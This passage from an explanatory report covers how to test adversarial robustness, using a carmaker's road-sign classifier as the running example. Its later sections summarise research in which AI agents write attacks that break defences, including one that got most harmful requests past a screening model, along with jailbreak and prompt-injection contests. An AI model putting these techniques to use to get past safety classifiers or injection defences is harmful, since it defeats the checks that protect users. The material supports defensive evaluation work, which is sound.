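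If relative robustness is 72% and clean accuracy is 98%, robust accuracy is between 70% and 72%. The carmaker can estimate clean accuracy from 5,000 labelled images with a standard error of 0.2 points, and leave the rest unlabelled. This method would not have worked on the million web images in CC1M, because nobody knew the models' clean accuracy there and many images had no correct category.

### The compute budget

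A 100-step attack on a million images takes 100 million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. According to Xie and colleagues, AutoAttack takes 4,900 steps per image, or 4.9 billion for the same million images. If a graphics processor completes 1,000 steps a second, the 100-step attack takes 28 hours and AutoAttack takes 57 days.

As specified in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take 1,900 steps in all, and Square makes up to 5,000 queries, which need only a forward pass. If a forward pass takes half as much compute as a full step, the total is equivalent to 4,400 steps. The published figure of 4,900 is therefore a reasonable estimate of compute, but it overstates the number of gradient calculations.

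Measured times are of the same order. The timing test by Xie and colleagues apparently used 10,000 images. At that rate, a million images would take 20 hours with their own 100-step attack and 26 days with AutoAttack. AutoAttack would have needed about 129 days for the five models in their study, which fits their estimate of several months.

All these step counts are upper limits, because a tester can stop attacking an image once the classifier gets it wrong. This saves the most steps on weak models. If 17% of images withstand the attack, as on CC1M, the test needs at least 17% of the steps, compared with at least 70% if 70% withstand it. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) saves more by also giving up on images that seem hard to attack and using those steps on others. However, an image may then count as robust only because the tester gave up too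 soon.

A two-stage test is cheaper still. The carmaker runs the 100-step attack on all the images and then runs AutoAttack on a random sample of m survivors. If a share s of all images survives the first attack, and AutoAttack fools a share q of the sample, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx s(1-q),\qquad \text{added standard error} \approx s\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

Suppose 70% of the images survive the first attack, and AutoAttack then fools 0.5% of 10,000 survivors. The estimated robust accuracy is 69.65%, with a total standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Running AutoAttack alone on 10,000 random images would give a standard error of 0.46 points. If AutoAttack instead fools a large share of the survivors, the first attack was probably failing, and the testers need to find out why.

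| Test of a million images | Steps | Time on 1 processor | Time on 100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step attack on every image | 100 million | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| The same, plus AutoAttack on 10,000 survivors | 149 million | 41 hours | 25 minutes |
| 100-step sticker attack, averaged over 20 views | 2 billion | 23 days | 6 hours |
| AutoAttack on every image | 4.9 billion | 57 days | 14 hours |

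At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, even the last test costs about $4,100. Having three people label every image, at five seconds per label and $15 an hour, would cost $62,500. Computation is therefore a minor expense for a carmaker with one product, but it can be a serious obstacle for a university group testing dozens of models.

Such groups often take shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB attack. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. Using fewer images adds random error, which a tester can calculate, but using fewer steps always makes the model look more robust. A tester who has to save computation should therefore reduce the number of images first.

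Quick screening can help choose between candidate models. *Auto-ART* includes a measure that is about 30 times faster than an ordinary attack and ranks roughly nine out of ten pairs of models the same way as AutoAttack. That is accurate enough to drop the worst candidates, but not to approve a product.

### The weakest cases and the whole product

After the first attack, the carmaker can divide the million images into groups by sign, weather, distance and country, and look for the groups with the lowest scores. Some groups will score low by chance. If there are 1,000 groups of 100 images and true robust accuracy is 70% in all of them, the lowest score will still be around 55%. The testers should therefore collect new images for the worst groups and test again, because a group that scores badly twice probably has a real weakness.

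The carmaker then prints the most effective stickers and drives past them at realistic speeds. The road tests by Wang and colleagues showed that a car's memory of signs can change the result, so this stage has to use the complete system. The carmaker also has to limit how many stickers it tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a sticker works on fewer than 5% of drives takes 59 drives in which it never works, so 20 stickers would take 1,180 drives.

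### The pass mark and later updates

The carmaker should choose the attacks, the images and the pass mark before it sees any results. For example, it might require that the lower end of the 95% interval for robust accuracy be above 65% in every driving condition, and that no sticker make the network miss a stop sign on the test track. The 65% threshold is a judgment based on how much harm an error does and what else in the car would prevent an accident. Requiring only that a new version be at least as robust as the one already on the road is easier to justify, but it allows the old version's weaknesses to remain.

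Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass by luck. A classifier with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Each new attempt needs new images and a stricter pass mark, and the final report should include the number of attempts.

Testers have to run the attacks again after every update. Saved adversarial examples are a quick check for old faults, but they were tailored to the previous version, so the new version may withstand them and still fail against newly generated ones. Testing both versions on the same original images makes small differences between them easier to detect.

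### Who writes the adaptive attacks

Standard attacks can fail against an unusual defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes an attack for one family of defences, which add dummy categories to the network. Altered images tend to land in a dummy category, which the defence then converts back into the right answer. AutoAttack is designed to raise any other category above the correct one, so it can wrongly count a dummy category as a success.

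An attacker who knows the defence can do far more damage. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With JPEG compression of the image, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

Traditionally, an expert has to study each defence and write such an attack by hand, and few people have the expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far AI agents can replace these experts. An agent receives the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial examples within a set perturbation budget, with no limit on time or computation. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The best group of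 agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best single model mentioned, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences.

An earlier version of the paper reports the stages at which the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

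Half of the 40 failures therefore came at the first step, getting research code to run in the required form. A company testing its own product already has working code, and once Claude 3.7 Sonnet had usable gradients, it broke half of the defences. The models tested also date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

*Claudini* (2026) gave an agent the more general task of inventing attack algorithms for language models. The agent received code and results for 33 existing attacks, proposed a new one, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the result to design the next. After about 100 rounds, the researchers tested the new algorithms on examples the agent had not seen.

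One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. The best new attack got 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing attack. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input, an attack the agent had developed on other models succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

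Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. That is reasonable for defences that resemble known ones, since anyone can check a successful attack by running it. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the two best agents independently found the same idea and may miss the same attacks.

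### Large tests of language models

The largest public security tests have involved language models. In a jailbreak, users try to get forbidden content from a model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model processes, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against both. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, often measured on a fixed list of known attacks. The researchers chose an adaptive attack for each defence, used it to propose prompts, scored the results, and used the scores to improve the next prompts. Success rates rose above 90% for most defences. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive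 attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, another defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors let 71% of attacks through.

A contest with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This shows that a company relying on the search alone would have missed many weaknesses. It does not show that a typical person beats the search, because the comparison combines the results of hundreds of people.

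Public competitions apply the same idea on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest with cash prizes run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. This success rate of about 3% does not measure how often the agents would fail in ordinary use, because participants repeat attacks that work and abandon those that do not. Competitions mainly produce a collection of successful attacks.

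Several other tests found that fixed attacks miss much of what adaptive ones find. *AutoDojo* (2026) found this for prompt injection after testing ten defences on five models. The attacker in *Adaptive Adversaries* was a language model that could read each reply and change its approach. It succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on its first attempt and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Pooling the successes of three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many different attacks as the best model did alone, so using several is worthwhile.

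The number of attempts also matters when the attacks stay the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some cases must be much harder to break than others. Testers have to make repeated attempts to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, because they cannot calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

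Running so many attempts also makes it harder to decide which ones succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models, in hundreds of thousands of attempts. If a judge wrongly reported success in 1% of 300,000 attempts, it would add 3,000 false successes. The study therefore counted an attack only if at least four of five judge models agreed. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required a majority of three judges. It found that the models blocked nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and that most successes came from adaptive attacks. Judge models can also be fooled, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

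### Forecasting rare failures

A test with no failures in 10,000 tries cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 3 in 10,000, which would mean almost 300,000 failures in a service that handles a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure.

Any request to a language model has some probability of producing a harmful answer. If that probability is one in a million, asking once will almost never reveal it, but a tester can calculate it directly because the model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Jones and colleagues found that the highest such probability in a sample of requests rises predictably as the sample grows. Suppose it is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If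 the trend continues, the worst of a million requests will have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer.

Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A similar method might work for the road-sign classifier, using the size of the smallest successful sticker instead of the probability. If the smallest sticker shrinks steadily as the sample grows, the carmaker can estimate how small it will be among all the signs its cars will pass.

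Forecasting assumes that the trend will continue and that future inputs will resemble those in the test. An attacker who searches for unusual inputs breaks the second assumption. Forecasts are therefore better suited to estimating how often a model will fail in ordinary use than to replacing adaptive attacks.

### What rules and standards ask for

None of the main documents sets a sample size or a pass mark for adversarial robustness.

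NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised in 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes defences and their limits. The guide helps companies write a threat model, but does not specify how robust a product must be.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds for a range of inputs. The company chooses the property and the range.

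Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 would affect the road-sign classifier only indirectly, through requirements that the European Commission adds to those rules.

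Writing a leaderboard score into law is risky because a new attack can quickly lower the score, and a pass mark for small pixel changes could push developers towards training that weakens a product against other attacks. But a legal standard of "appropriate" lets a company choose an easy test. A regulator could instead require the company to disclose its threat model, the source and number of its images, the attacks it ran, and the pass mark it set beforehand, so that others could judge whether the test was serious.

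### Open or secret test data

If the carmaker publishes its test images, outsiders can check the labels, repeat the attacks and notice which conditions are missing. But developers can then tune their classifiers to those images. Recht and colleagues rebuilt test sets of ordinary photographs, and their results suggest that such tuning does less harm there than many people feared. Published attacks are a bigger problem, because *The Attacker Moves Second* found that a developer can train a model to block every one of them without making the model much harder to attack in other ways.

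If test data is secret, developers can't tune directly on it, but outsiders can't find its mistakes, and each published score still reveals a little about it. If 1,000 equally good classifiers were tested on 10,000 secret images, the best could score about 1.5 percentage points too high by luck. With a million images, the error would be about 0.15 points, so a large secret test set stays useful for longer. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and a sample of the images, keep the rest secret, limit submissions, and replace the images regularly.

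### Access for outside testers

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to stop looking for weaknesses once the results are good, but they need access to the model. Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse that access, since the parameters are valuable and a leak would help attackers.

Tests of language models give some idea of what testers lose without inside knowledge. One of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* runs a model twice, the second time with a different task, and compares its actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The 76% result would have been enough to reject the defence. But for the JPEG defence on web-shop pages, testing without inside knowledge would have made accuracy under attack look almost five times as high as it was. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recommend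 telling human testers about every defence in the system.

The carmaker can provide much of this access without handing over a copy of the classifier. Testers could work on the carmaker's computers, or send images to a service that returns outputs and gradients but not the parameters. Someone could still use the gradients to train a copy, so the service would need identity checks, a record of all queries and a contract that forbids copying. The testers should be free to publish their results once the carmaker has had time to fix any faults, because otherwise buyers and regulators cannot tell whether a product passed or its bad results were kept private.
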